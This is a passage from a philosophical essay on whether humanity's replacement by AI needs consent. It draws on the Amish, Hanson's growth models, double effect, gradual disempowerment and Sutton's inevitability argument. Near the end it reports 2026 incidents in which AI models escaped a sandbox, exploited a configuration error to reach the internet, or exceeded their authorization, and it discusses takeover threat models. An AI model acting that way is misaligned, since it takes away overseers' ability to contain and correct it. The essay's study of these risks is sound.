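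The number of people affected can even help the successionist's case. Suppose each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of refusing some proposal, independently of everyone else. A group of a thousand would agree unanimously about 37 percent of the time, but among 8.2 billion people, about 8.2 million would refuse. Humanity will never agree unanimously to anything, so a successionist can fairly say that nobody has a duty to obtain unanimous consent.

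That is a good answer to a critic who wants unanimous consent before anyone launches a chatbot, but it doesn't justify killing people without their consent. If consent stopped being necessary once a group was too large to agree, killing a billion people would be easier to justify than killing a thousand.

How many people a change affects matters little compared with whether it leaves anyone outside it, because those people can show that another way of life is still possible and sometimes offer it to others.

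### Staying out by permission

The Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people, nearly all in the United States, have stayed out of much of industrial life. Each local congregation decides which technologies its members may use. Many allow a shared telephone in a shed but not one in the house, and many let members ride in cars but not own them. Young people decide for themselves whether to be baptized into the church, and most join. They can see how their neighbours live, so they know more about the way of life they are refusing than most people knew about it when they adopted it.

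But the Amish could not have done this if everyone else had insisted on stopping them. In 1965, officials in Iowa tried to take Amish children to a public school by bus, and some of the children ran into a cornfield to escape. That same year, Congress exempted self-employed Amish from Social Security, which they objected to on religious grounds. In 1972, the Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not force Amish parents to keep their children in school past the eighth grade. A group can be free to opt out even when some of its members aren't. Justice William Douglas partly dissented because he thought the court should have asked the children what they wanted.

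Foragers have depended even more on other people's restraint. In 2002 Botswana's government evicted San people, some of whom still hunted and gathered, from the Central Kalahari Game Reserve. Four years later the country's High Court ruled that the government had wrongfully deprived them of their land. In 1880 a British officer carried off six people from North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, and two of them soon died. The islanders drive visitors away with arrows, and in 2018 they killed an American missionary who had landed there. But arrows would not stop the Indian navy, and the islanders are still on their own because India forbids anyone to approach.

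A successionist could offer people who reject AI rule the same arrangement, with land where they could live as they liked. This is a serious proposal, and much better than killing them. However, the San could go to court, and the Amish are protected by laws that their neighbours have reason to uphold, since those laws protect the neighbours' religious freedom too. If AIs controlled everything, people on a reserve would need some similar way to restrain the AIs, or the AIs could take the land whenever they wanted it. If people did have such a restraint, humanity would not have completely lost control.

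Groups can opt out of a trend toward smaller families, so humanity would die out through low birth rates only if every group able to sustain itself stopped having enough children. The Amish, for example, have large families, and their population has been doubling about every twenty years. If they alone went on having children, humanity would not die out. People almost never all make the same choice, so if humanity did die out this way, there would be good reason to suspect that something other than free choice had caused it.

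Merger leaves people the most room to opt out. Those who declined implants might live alongside those who accepted them, much as the Amish live alongside people with cars. Whether this could last would depend on whether both groups still lived under the same laws.

### Learning from people outside the change

People who stay out of a change can also help everyone else see its effects. In a study published in 2016, researchers compared Amish schoolchildren with those of the Hutterites, a religious group that has similar European ancestry but farms with modern machinery. Asthma was about four times as common among the Hutterite children. The Amish children's homes contained more microbes from farm animals, which may have protected them. Researchers could not have made this comparison if every farming family had mechanized at the same time. Similarly, we can judge France's nuclear programme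 partly by comparing France with Austria and Denmark, which refused to have one.

The roughly 2 billion people who are offline make a poor comparison group for people online, because most of them didn't choose to be offline. Internet use is 93 percent in high-income countries and 32 percent in low-income ones, according to IT-Online's *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (2026). If people online are healthier, that may only be because they are richer.

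A good comparison can prevent most of the loss from a bad result. In the earlier example about waiting, going ahead everywhere at once had an average value of 60, with an 80 percent chance of +100 and a 20 percent chance of −100. If one of ten equal regions went first, and the others copied it only if it turned out well, a bad result would mean a loss of 10 instead of 100, and the average value would rise to 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 10 = 78. The people in the first region would still bear the risk for everyone else, so the arrangement would need their agreement.

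Although nobody planned it, some places took up farming and factories first, and others could to some extent see the results before following. Replacing humanity with AI mostly can't happen this way. An AI system powerful enough to take permanent control of one country probably could not be confined to it, and human extinction could not happen in one country first. Merging with AI is again the exception, since a few volunteers could go first and the others could watch what happened to them.

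### Does slowness help?

A slow change gives people time to adapt and governments time to act. When power looms ruined the handloom weavers, many of their children had time to learn another trade. If machines had replaced every weaver within a month and every other worker within a year, those children would have had no other trade to learn.

But a slow pace helps people only if they know what is happening while they can still stop it, and early farmers had little chance of noticing the change they were part of. A gradual loss of control to AI might be similar, with each step too small to fight over. A sudden attempt to seize power would at least be obvious.

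### Hanson's ever faster modes of growth

Robin Hanson's work on economic history gives the successionist the best reason to think that a sudden global change would be nothing new. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) models two million years of world economic output as a series of growth modes, each with a steady doubling time. In the version Hanson prefers, output doubled every 224,000 years under foraging and every 909 years under farming, and the industrial economy will double every 6.3 years once it is fully established. Farming grew about 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry grows about 140 times as fast as farming. Another jump of similar size would produce an economy that doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

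In Hanson's account, a new mode starts as a small sector inside the old economy and keeps growing at its own faster rate until it is so large that the whole economy grows at that rate. He combines the old mode's output *x* and the new mode's output *y* as (*xᵃ* + *yᵃ*)^(1/*a*), where a higher *a* means a more abrupt transition. He estimates *a* at 2.4 for farming, which competed with foraging for land and labour, and at only 0.094 for industry, which also helped farmers. In his illustration of a next transition, people would first notice the change in 2041, and within six years the economy would grow by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

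Hanson admits that this sounds fantastic, but points out that a forecast of the earlier transitions would have sounded just as fantastic. A farmer in 1700 would hardly have believed that an economy could double in the time it takes a child to grow up. The successionist can say that if suddenness makes consent necessary, then industrialization required consent too.

But the series contains only two transitions between human economies. Hanson gets a third by treating the growth of animal brains over some 550 million years as an earlier mode, though he notes that it isn't directly comparable. His forecast assumes that the size of each jump is a random draw from the same distribution. Even if that is right, two draws are weak evidence about the next one. Of the two past jumps and the next one, each is equally likely to be the largest, and equally likely to be the smallest, so there is a two-in-three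 chance that the next jump will fall outside the range of the old ones. If brains count as well, the chance is still one in two.

The forecast also depends heavily on which curve he fits. His other model, a simple sum of four exponentials, fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7. It implies a next doubling time of anywhere from under three weeks to four years. *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson's less technical account, puts industry's growth at only about 60 times the rate of farming's, because it uses the economy's actual doubling time of about fifteen years.

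Hanson tested his models using only data up to 1900. One predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, and the other predicted 22-fold. It actually grew 37-fold. The first result is impressive, but industry was well established by 1900, so the test shows that a model can extend a growth mode that has already begun. It doesn't show that anyone could have predicted industry from the history of farming. Hanson concludes that his estimates of timing are less reliable than those of growth rates, and in the abstract of his later revision he writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

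Other economists see different patterns in the past. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, models growth as accelerating smoothly, with the growth rate roughly proportional to the size of the economy raised to the power 0.55. In his model, output becomes infinite, with 2047 as the median year. He doesn't take that literally, but thinks it may mean that the world economy is less stable than it looks and could either grow enormously or collapse. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts rather than exponentially, although the size of those amounts changed in the distant past.

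Forecasts of this kind have gone badly wrong before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to two thousand years of world population data, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. According to Our World in Data, population growth peaked at 2.2 percent a year in 1962 and 1963 and has since halved.

Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* describes a more cautious argument that, because growth has sped up greatly over history and nobody fully understands why, we should give some probability to its happening again. That seems about as much as so few cases can support. This possibility is a reason to prepare for a sudden change, but it has no bearing on whether people are entitled to refuse one.

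Hanson also compares each mode's speed with that of the previous mode, but consent depends on its speed relative to human lives, which have not sped up in the same way. Under farming, output took about 36 generations to double. Under industry it doubles several times in a lifetime, which was still slow enough for the mill workers' grandchildren to win the vote. If it doubled every two weeks and nothing slowed it down, it would grow about 67 million-fold in a year, and a law that took a year to pass would be out of date before it came into force. Hanson could answer that AI would speed up government too. It might, but if only AIs could decide fast enough, people would have to let them govern to keep up.

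## Does it matter that someone would intend or knowingly accept the outcome?

Critics of the precedent argument may care less about a change's speed than about who started it. Nobody who sowed wild wheat 11,000 years ago meant to bring about cities, taxes or a world of eight billion people. By contrast, some people building AI could intend for it to replace humanity, and others could keep building it while expecting that outcome. If a harm is worse when somebody chose it, replacing humanity differs from the adoption of farming in a way that seems to matter.

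Some people welcome succession. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called future machines our "mind children" and was less alarmed by them than many others were. The essay also claims that most people who work on making AI more capable know the basic arguments that humans would lose control of it. It cites no survey, but the claim is hard to doubt for industry leaders. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Still, someone who thinks a disaster is possible and works to prevent it doesn't expect or want it.

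### One ending, reached in three ways

Suppose that in 2100 AI systems run the world, people can't take power back from them, and nobody asked people whether they wanted this.

A successionist laboratory might have built the AI systems in order to hand the world over to them, because its founders thought machines would make better use of the future. A commercial laboratory might have built the same systems to make money, after its own forecasters told the board that the product would probably end human control. Or there might have been no such laboratory, and thousands of ordinary firms might have replaced their managers with AI because it was cheaper, without foreseeing where this would lead.

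Blame differs a great deal between these histories. The successionists intended the outcome. The board didn't, but it knowingly accepted the outcome for money, and many people would blame it just as much. A founder who sincerely believed he was improving the universe may even seem a better person than a director who gave up human self-government for a quarter's profits. The firms deserve little blame, unless they could easily have found out what they were contributing to.

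The duty to ask the public first depends on foresight. The successionists and the board both knew what was coming, so both could have asked. The firms couldn't have asked about an outcome they had never thought of. At most they, or more plausibly their governments, had a duty to look ahead. Only the successionists wanted the result, but that doesn't affect who had a duty to ask.

A woman born in 2101 has no say in how her country is run, and neither she nor her parents agreed to that. Both are true whether or not anyone intended the outcome, so the lack of consent can't come from anyone's intention.

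People can have a complaint about an outcome that somebody foresaw but didn't intend. A defender of the precedent argument may reply that the firms wronged nobody, because the people of 2100 have suffered a misfortune, like a drought, and only somebody's intention could make it a wrong. This is partly right, since it is hard to complain of someone who couldn't have known. But the board foresaw the outcome, even though it didn't intend it. The people of 2100 therefore have much the same complaint against the board as against the successionists. Both disposed of their future without asking, which is wrong even without intention, though intention makes it worse.

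Intention also doesn't make every unwanted change a serious wrong. In 1955, about 83 percent of Swedish voters chose to keep driving on the left. Parliament later decided to switch to the right anyway, and the country did so in September 1967. The change was deliberate, yet hardly anyone regards it as an injustice. Drivers lost little, and they could vote out the parliament that had overruled them.

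### Using people and removing them

Many philosophers think intention affects whether an act is permissible, as well as how much blame the person deserves. According to the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the example of a terror bomber, who kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, and a tactical bomber, who attacks a military target knowing that the bombs will kill just as many civilians nearby. Many people think that only the tactical bomber could be acting permissibly.

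The doctrine doesn't excuse every harm that people foresee but don't intend. The good has to be important enough to justify the harm, and the person has to look for less harmful ways of achieving it. A doctor who treated kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine would have no defence, even if he wanted only to stop the pain. The commercial laboratory never wanted people to lose control, but its board would also have no defence for ending human self-government for the sake of profit. It would have a better case if it had been looking for cures for cancer, but it would still have to show that specialized tools couldn't have found them.

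According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on double effect, when a doctor relieves a dying patient's pain with drugs that may hasten death, part of the justification is that the patient, or someone entitled to speak for the patient, has agreed. The entry notes that this requirement isn't naturally part of weighing harms against benefits. Even with good intentions and a favourable balance of benefits, a doctor can have no right to inject a patient who refuses. So even where the doctrine permits a side effect, consent may still be needed.

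The successionists might also appeal to the doctrine of double effect. They could say that they wanted only for the machines to flourish, and that humanity's loss of power was a by-product. This defense raises what philosophers call the problem of closeness, which is the difficulty of saying when a harm is so close to what someone intends that they must intend it too. Jonathan Bennett's version of the terror bomber says that he needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over. McMahan (1994) points out in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* that a doctrine that accepts such narrow descriptions of what people intend will permit almost anything.

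Whether people think a result was intended also depends on whether they approve of it. The philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman who approves a new programme to raise profits, knowing that it will harm the environment and not caring either way. 82 percent said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would help the environment instead, only 23 percent said that he helped it intentionally. The chairman is much like the commercial laboratory's board, so a critic who says that the board ended human control on purpose may really be expressing disapproval of the result.

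In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Warren Quinn (1989) tries to draw the line in a way that is harder to evade, by asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves his purpose. If he does, and they are harmed through it, he has harmed them directly, even if the harm itself was no use to him. The terror bomber needs civilians under his bombs, while the tactical bomber would be glad to find the area empty. Quinn thinks direct harm isn't always wrong, but needs a stronger justification than indirect harm.

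Quinn also separates direct harm in which the agent benefits from the victims' presence and uses them for an end from direct harm in which the agent removes victims who are in the way. He suggests that using people is harder to justify. A successionist laboratory could do both. It would be using people if it tricked millions of them into training their own replacements, and it would be removing an obstacle if it disabled governments that might switch the machines off. The commercial laboratory does neither to humanity as a whole, because it would be just as satisfied with its profits if people stayed in charge.

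History gives some reason to doubt that removing people is a lesser wrong than using them. Slaveholders in the Americas wanted people for their labour, while many settlers wanted the people already living there off the land. It is far from obvious that those whom settlers killed or drove away were wronged less than those who were enslaved.

Quinn's explanation of why direct harm is worse comes close to being about consent. In his view, someone who harms a person directly makes an offensive presumption that the victim is available for his purposes. A volunteer in a drug trial has made herself available, but a prisoner whom a doctor secretly injects has not. If this presumption makes the doctor's act so offensive, the doctrine gets part of its force from the lack of consent.

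Other philosophers dispute the explanation. Steinhoff (2018) argues in *Wild Goose Chase* that people who violate the doctrine need not presume anything of the kind. *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014) defends a version of the doctrine that builds on Quinn's distinction. In *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism*, Nye thinks that a rule against bad intentions shows a narcissistic concern with our own moral purity, and he prefers to read the doctrine as a claim about harmful means. Critics of succession could take this as a warning against focusing so much on the motives of people like Faggella that they neglect what would happen to everyone else.

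### Earlier changes that had authors

Some earlier changes, such as the beginnings of farming, were largely unplanned, but people chose others knowing who would be harmed. Landowners who petitioned for enclosure knew who would lose grazing on the common. Colonial settlement also involved deliberate decisions. In 1830 the US Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which authorized the president to exchange the lands of Native American nations in the east for territory west of the Mississippi. The House passed it by 102 votes to 97, after opponents had explained who would suffer. The Cherokee later sent Congress a petition with more than 15,000 signatures against the treaty that gave up their land. The army still forced most of them west in 1838, and by a common estimate about 4,000 died.

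A successionist can truthfully cite the removal of the Cherokee to show that planned succession wouldn't be the first change people imposed on others knowing who would lose. But the precedent argument works best with changes that hardly anyone regrets, and few people now defend the removal, so this precedent counts against succession.

Successionists deserve some credit for proposing a fate they would mostly share, unlike the Congress of 1830, which was giving away other people's homes. The AI researcher who told Vox that he was "okay with it" if humans did not survive was presumably including himself. It is braver to share a fate you impose on others than to escape it, but sharing it doesn't mean that they have agreed to it.

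Fossil fuels fall between farming and the removal of the Cherokee, because people started burning them without knowing the harm and continued after learning of it. The engineers who installed steam engines in British coal mines in the eighteenth century did not know that burning coal could warm the planet. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that it could, but he expected the warming to be slow and later wrote that it would be welcome. By 1965 scientific advisers were warning President Lyndon Johnson about it. In 1992 governments agreed on a treaty to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, but over the next thirty years annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than half.

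Coal gives off the same gas whether or not the person burning it knows how it affects the climate, but knowing changes what that person owes to others. A mine owner in 1750 couldn't have asked the people of the Maldives about rising seas, because nobody knew that burning coal would raise them. By 1992 the Maldives' government was stating its views in climate negotiations, and emissions kept rising without its agreement. Hardly anyone intended to flood the Maldives. The people there had no effective say in either year, but by 1992 they could reasonably blame somebody for that, as they couldn't have in 1750.

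In 1992, governments and oil companies had an excuse for not abandoning fossil fuels immediately. Billions of people already depended on these fuels for food, heat and work, and many would have died if everyone had stopped using them at once. AI developers who ignore warnings now mostly lack that excuse, because the warnings came before most people depended on AI. Their excuse will become stronger as people come to rely on AI.

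### Succession without an author

People's choices can lead to outcomes that nobody chose. The economist Alfred Kahn explained how in a 1966 essay, "The Tyranny of Small Decisions". His example, which Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells, was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. The trains were slow and uncomfortable but ran in all weathers, so people drove, flew or took the bus in good weather and took the train in bad. Each traveller assumed that the train would still be there next time it snowed. But the railway had to make a single decision for everyone, and because it wasn't earning enough, it closed the line in May 1959, to its passengers' dismay.

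The passengers were in the same position as the villagers who lost their shop, and Kahn also denied that their separate choices amounted to a vote for the result. He suggested checking whether people wanted such a loss by asking each person how much they would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains running. If the pledges total more than people actually spent on tickets, they valued the railway more than their purchases showed.

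Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, found the same pattern in the loss of wild places. Between 1950 and 1970, almost half of the marshland on the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared. Nobody planned this. People converted hundreds of small tracts one at a time, and no authority considered the coast as a whole. Odum says the public would probably have chosen to preserve the marshes if asked. He cites no poll, but both states passed laws to protect their coastal wetlands in the 1960s, which suggests he was right.

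Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that human control over society could disappear in a similar way. One reason economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Another, which may matter more, is that none of them can work without people. In the United States, about 60 percent of national output has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of output. Firms grow and roast coffee because people want it and have wages to buy it with.

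AI could gradually remove this dependence on people. Competition would push firms to hand their decisions to AI, much as in *The Silent Consensus*. As AI does more of the work, less money reaches workers, and firms have less reason to make what workers want. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits may become less responsive to their citizens, as oil-funded governments often are, because they don't need their citizens' taxes. Even culture has depended on people so far. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, but one that AI systems could spread among themselves would not need human followers.

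Kulveit and colleagues also explain why people might fail to stop this even if they noticed it. Trying to fix one problem can make another worse. For example, if workers lose their wages and the government pays everyone an income instead, the workers are no longer poor, but they now depend completely on a state that no longer needs them.

In the milder outcome, people are richer than ever but decide less and less. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. Neither outcome requires what Kulveit and colleagues call a "deliberate scheme", and every AI system involved might do exactly what its owner asked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), another survey of AI risks, also classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and not caused by any single agent.

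In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) thinks that such accounts leave out how people respond. He objects that each harm in them makes the next one worse, while almost nobody organizes meaningful opposition. He borrows an image from Alex Roland's book *War and Technology*, in which a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. People therefore act both when they invent a technology and when they adopt it.

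This seems right as a criticism of the forecast, because people have fought over far smaller changes. Resistance also affects how long a change can go on without anyone deciding on it, since once people organize against it, somebody has to either defeat them or give way. Textile machines may have spread through Yorkshire without a plan, but Parliament made a decision when it repealed the laws that the croppers wanted enforced. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI companies already have an incentive to oppose some regulation for the sake of future profits. A company that spent years defeating limits on AI couldn't honestly say afterwards that the loss of human control had just happened.

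A manager who expects gradual disempowerment and automates anyway has accepted it, which can matter in the same way as intending it. His own part can be significant even though he may feel it is too small to matter. Suppose that 10,000 firms contribute equally to a 10-percentage-point increase in the chance that humanity permanently loses control. Each firm then adds a 1 in 100,000 chance. Since 8.2 billion people would lose control, the expected number who lose it because of each firm is 82,000.

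These numbers are invented. A better excuse for the manager than the size of his share is that if he holds back, a competitor will probably take his place, and the risk won't fall at all. That is a good reason not to blame him much. It is also a reason to want a decision that binds every firm, but it isn't evidence that the public has agreed.

### Could succession violate nobody's rights?

A successionist can go further and argue that everyone on this path could act within their rights. Firms choose whom to employ, customers choose what to buy, and parliaments pass laws in the usual way. Nobody steals, threatens or lies. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just. If so, the people who end up without control have lost a fair competition, and nobody owed them a chance to consent to the result. Early farming may have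 spread through many valleys in the same way.

This is the best defence of unintended succession, and such a path may well have no culprit. But Nozick himself limited what people can acquire by fair steps. He said nobody may take over the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like. If AI-run companies bought up so much land and energy that people couldn't afford to eat, those people would have a complaint even by his standards.

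Nozick's limit doesn't help people who are comfortable but powerless, so their complaint has to rest on something other than property. A citizen who sells everything she owns still has her vote, because selling property doesn't give up her share in governing. If votes stop affecting anything important, she loses that share even though she is still on the electoral roll.

It also matters that individually harmless steps can add up to harm. Odum mentions Los Angeles, where the air grew worse in the 1940s and 1950s as people added one factory or family car at a time. No driver wronged anybody by going to work in 1945. But in the 1960s California began to limit exhaust emissions, and drivers lost a right that nobody had thought to question when there were fewer cars. A process may break no existing rule only because people haven't yet made the rule they need.

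A successionist could answer that elected parliaments might hand over power lawfully, with voters' approval at every stage. John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that a legislature cannot give its power away, because the people entrusted it to make laws, not to make new legislators. A parliament that let AI systems take over its work one statute at a time would be making new legislators, even if it never declared this in a statute.

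## Is there a real choice to put to people this time?

If a legislature can't give the people's power away, perhaps the people could do it themselves in a vote. But asking people for their agreement makes sense only if their answer could change something. Some successionists think AI succession is inevitable, and if they are right, it is pointless to complain that nobody agreed to it.

### Sutton's case that succession is inevitable

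Richard Sutton gave the clearest version of this view in his 2025 conversation with Patel. He argued in four steps. First, no government or organization gives humanity a unified point of view, so there is no consensus about how the world should be run. Second, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. Third, they will go beyond human-level intelligence to superintelligence. Fourth, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time. Sutton called these steps "clear and sure to happen", and concluded that AI or AI-enabled humans will inevitably succeed us. Patel accepted all four steps, but pressed him on whether this would be good.

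People can agree on one thing without sharing a government or agreeing on how to run the world. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including some whose governments barely spoke to each other. That agreement was fairly easy to accept because industry could find substitutes. Giving up superintelligence would be a far greater sacrifice, but fewer parties would have to agree at first, since only a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, can train the most advanced models.

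Sutton is probably right that researchers will work out intelligence eventually, unless civilization collapses first. But people living today can still have a lot to decide about an event that is almost certain in the long run. If there were a 1 percent chance each year of somebody building an AI that takes over, the chance over 300 years would be about 95 percent, which many people would call inevitable. Over the next 50 years it would be only about 40 percent, and halving the yearly chance would lower that to about 22 percent. Sutton thinks large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, are a dead end, so he has less reason than most people in the industry to think that time is short.

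His claim that researchers won't stop at human-level intelligence is a prediction about what people will choose, so he can't use it to show that they have no choice. Similarly, a smoker who says there is no point in asking him to quit, because he is going to keep smoking, hasn't shown that he is unable to quit.

The claim that the most intelligent things gain power is weak when we look only at humans, but much stronger when we compare species. Physicists seldom run countries, and a chess program that can beat every grandmaster owns nothing, but chimpanzees survive largely where we let them, even though they are stronger than we are. The claim also doesn't require most AIs to seek power. If many different AI systems compete, the few that gather resources will end up with most of the resources. People could prevent this by refusing to let machines own property or command soldiers, but only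 while they could enforce that refusal.

If each of the four steps is 90 percent likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is only about 66 percent likely (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). At 80 percent a step, it is about 41 percent likely. Those odds are alarming, but the conclusion is still far from inevitable.

Sutton's conclusion also covers very different futures, from a world of enhanced humans who chose their enhancements to one in which AIs have killed everyone, and he accepts that some of the possible outcomes are bad. Even if some kind of succession were certain, people could still have a say in which kind, how soon, and who could take part.

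### From "someone will do it" to "we may do it"

Even if Sutton is right that somebody is bound to replace humanity with AI, it doesn't follow that anybody is entitled to, just as a murderer can't defend himself by saying that his victim would have died eventually.

People who build AI sometimes talk as if they could not stop it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a man at a big AI laboratory who told her that permanent rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome. But he saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived, and he thought "we cannot stop at this point". He may be right that his own resignation would change nothing. However, if everyone who works on superintelligence believes that nobody can stop it, they help to make that true.

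The same thing can happen between companies. Suppose each of five companies would rather stop than see humans lose control, but would rather carry on than be the only one to stop. All five carry on because each expects the others to. Each can honestly say that the others would carry on without it, yet all five would prefer an agreement to stop.

Someone might also take part to make the result less bad. Bernard Williams imagined an unemployed chemist called George who is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George hates these weapons, but if he turns the job down, it will go to a man who would pursue the research with more zeal. Amodei defends Anthropic in a similar way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers.

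This can be a good argument if George actually slows the research down, but it justifies only taking the job, not using the weapons. It may therefore support a developer who takes part to make succession less likely, but not one who wants succession.

### When people have held a technology back

People have held back useful technologies several times, though none of the cases is very close to AI. These precedents make Sutton's prediction that researchers won't stop less certain.

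In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked their colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, their colleagues complied. The following February, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules that required stricter precautions for experiments thought to be more dangerous.

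Asilomar shows that competing scientists can pause their experiments when they are worried. But the pause lasted only about seven months, and they met to decide how to start again. The scientists set the agenda themselves and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings. The US government turned their rules into guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as the experiments proved safer than people had feared.

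The restraint on cloning people has lasted much longer. After scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, dozens of countries banned cloning human babies. Nearly thirty years later, nobody has credibly shown that a cloned child exists. This restraint is impressive, especially since the United States has no federal ban and the UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning isn't binding.

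But hardly anyone would gain much from cloning a person. A cloned baby would take as long to grow up as any other baby, so a country that refused to clone people would not fall behind its rivals. The procedure was also dangerous and unreliable. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. One determined scientist was enough to break the related restraint on gene editing. In 2018 He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls in China, where a court later sent him to prison for three years.

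The Biological Weapons Convention, which Samuel cites, is closer to AI because it concerns military power. It came into force in 1975 and banned a whole class of weapons. The United States had already given up its biological weapons programme in 1969, which was easier for a country with thousands of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed bad meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, finally admitted the truth in 1992.

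The treaty had no inspectors, and an attempt to add some collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the proposal. For years, it mainly restrained countries that already intended to comply. Countries would be more tempted to cheat on a ban on superintelligence than in any of these cases, because whoever built it first might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. But such a ban might also be easier to verify. A weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine factory, but training the most advanced AI takes huge numbers of specialized chips and as much electricity as a town uses. Verification will become harder if developers learn to train such AI with fewer chips and less electricity.

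### What AI developers did in 2026

Some AI developers have stopped, which is more direct evidence that they can. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

In September OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day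 pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do in internal tests, according to Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal.

Anthropic's delay was longer, and Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted it. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive stage in which a model gains its basic abilities. Anthropic also decided to wait 14 days after training each new model before using it to research the next one's abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller experiments continued and that Anthropic was prepared to extend the delay if it was unhappy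 with its progress on security by January.

So developers can stop, even when it sets them back. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the September pause came at "a real competitive cost". But they stopped for days or weeks, always intending to start again, and their rivals kept going. By 19 November, Mowshowitz (2026) was listing new models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in *AI #195*, an issue of his AI newsletter. One was GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released less than two months after news broke that it was shelving GPT-6.1.

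The companies' leaders want to slow down without stopping. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

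In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI's benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can lead on safety, and that this makes other companies race too. Both could be right, since a company can improve its rivals' safety practices while also pushing those rivals to move faster.

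Amodei wants the law to make every company slow down. His proposals would let regulators block models whose safeguards don't match their abilities, and would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a model could build its successor without human involvement. The US government has so far preferred voluntary measures. In September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press reported that he vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

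OpenAI went further than Amodei in one respect. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, which could loosen as confidence in safety grew. They said that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). If OpenAI means this, it is a counterexample to Sutton's claim that researchers won't stop, but the promise is untested until OpenAI has to give something up to keep it.

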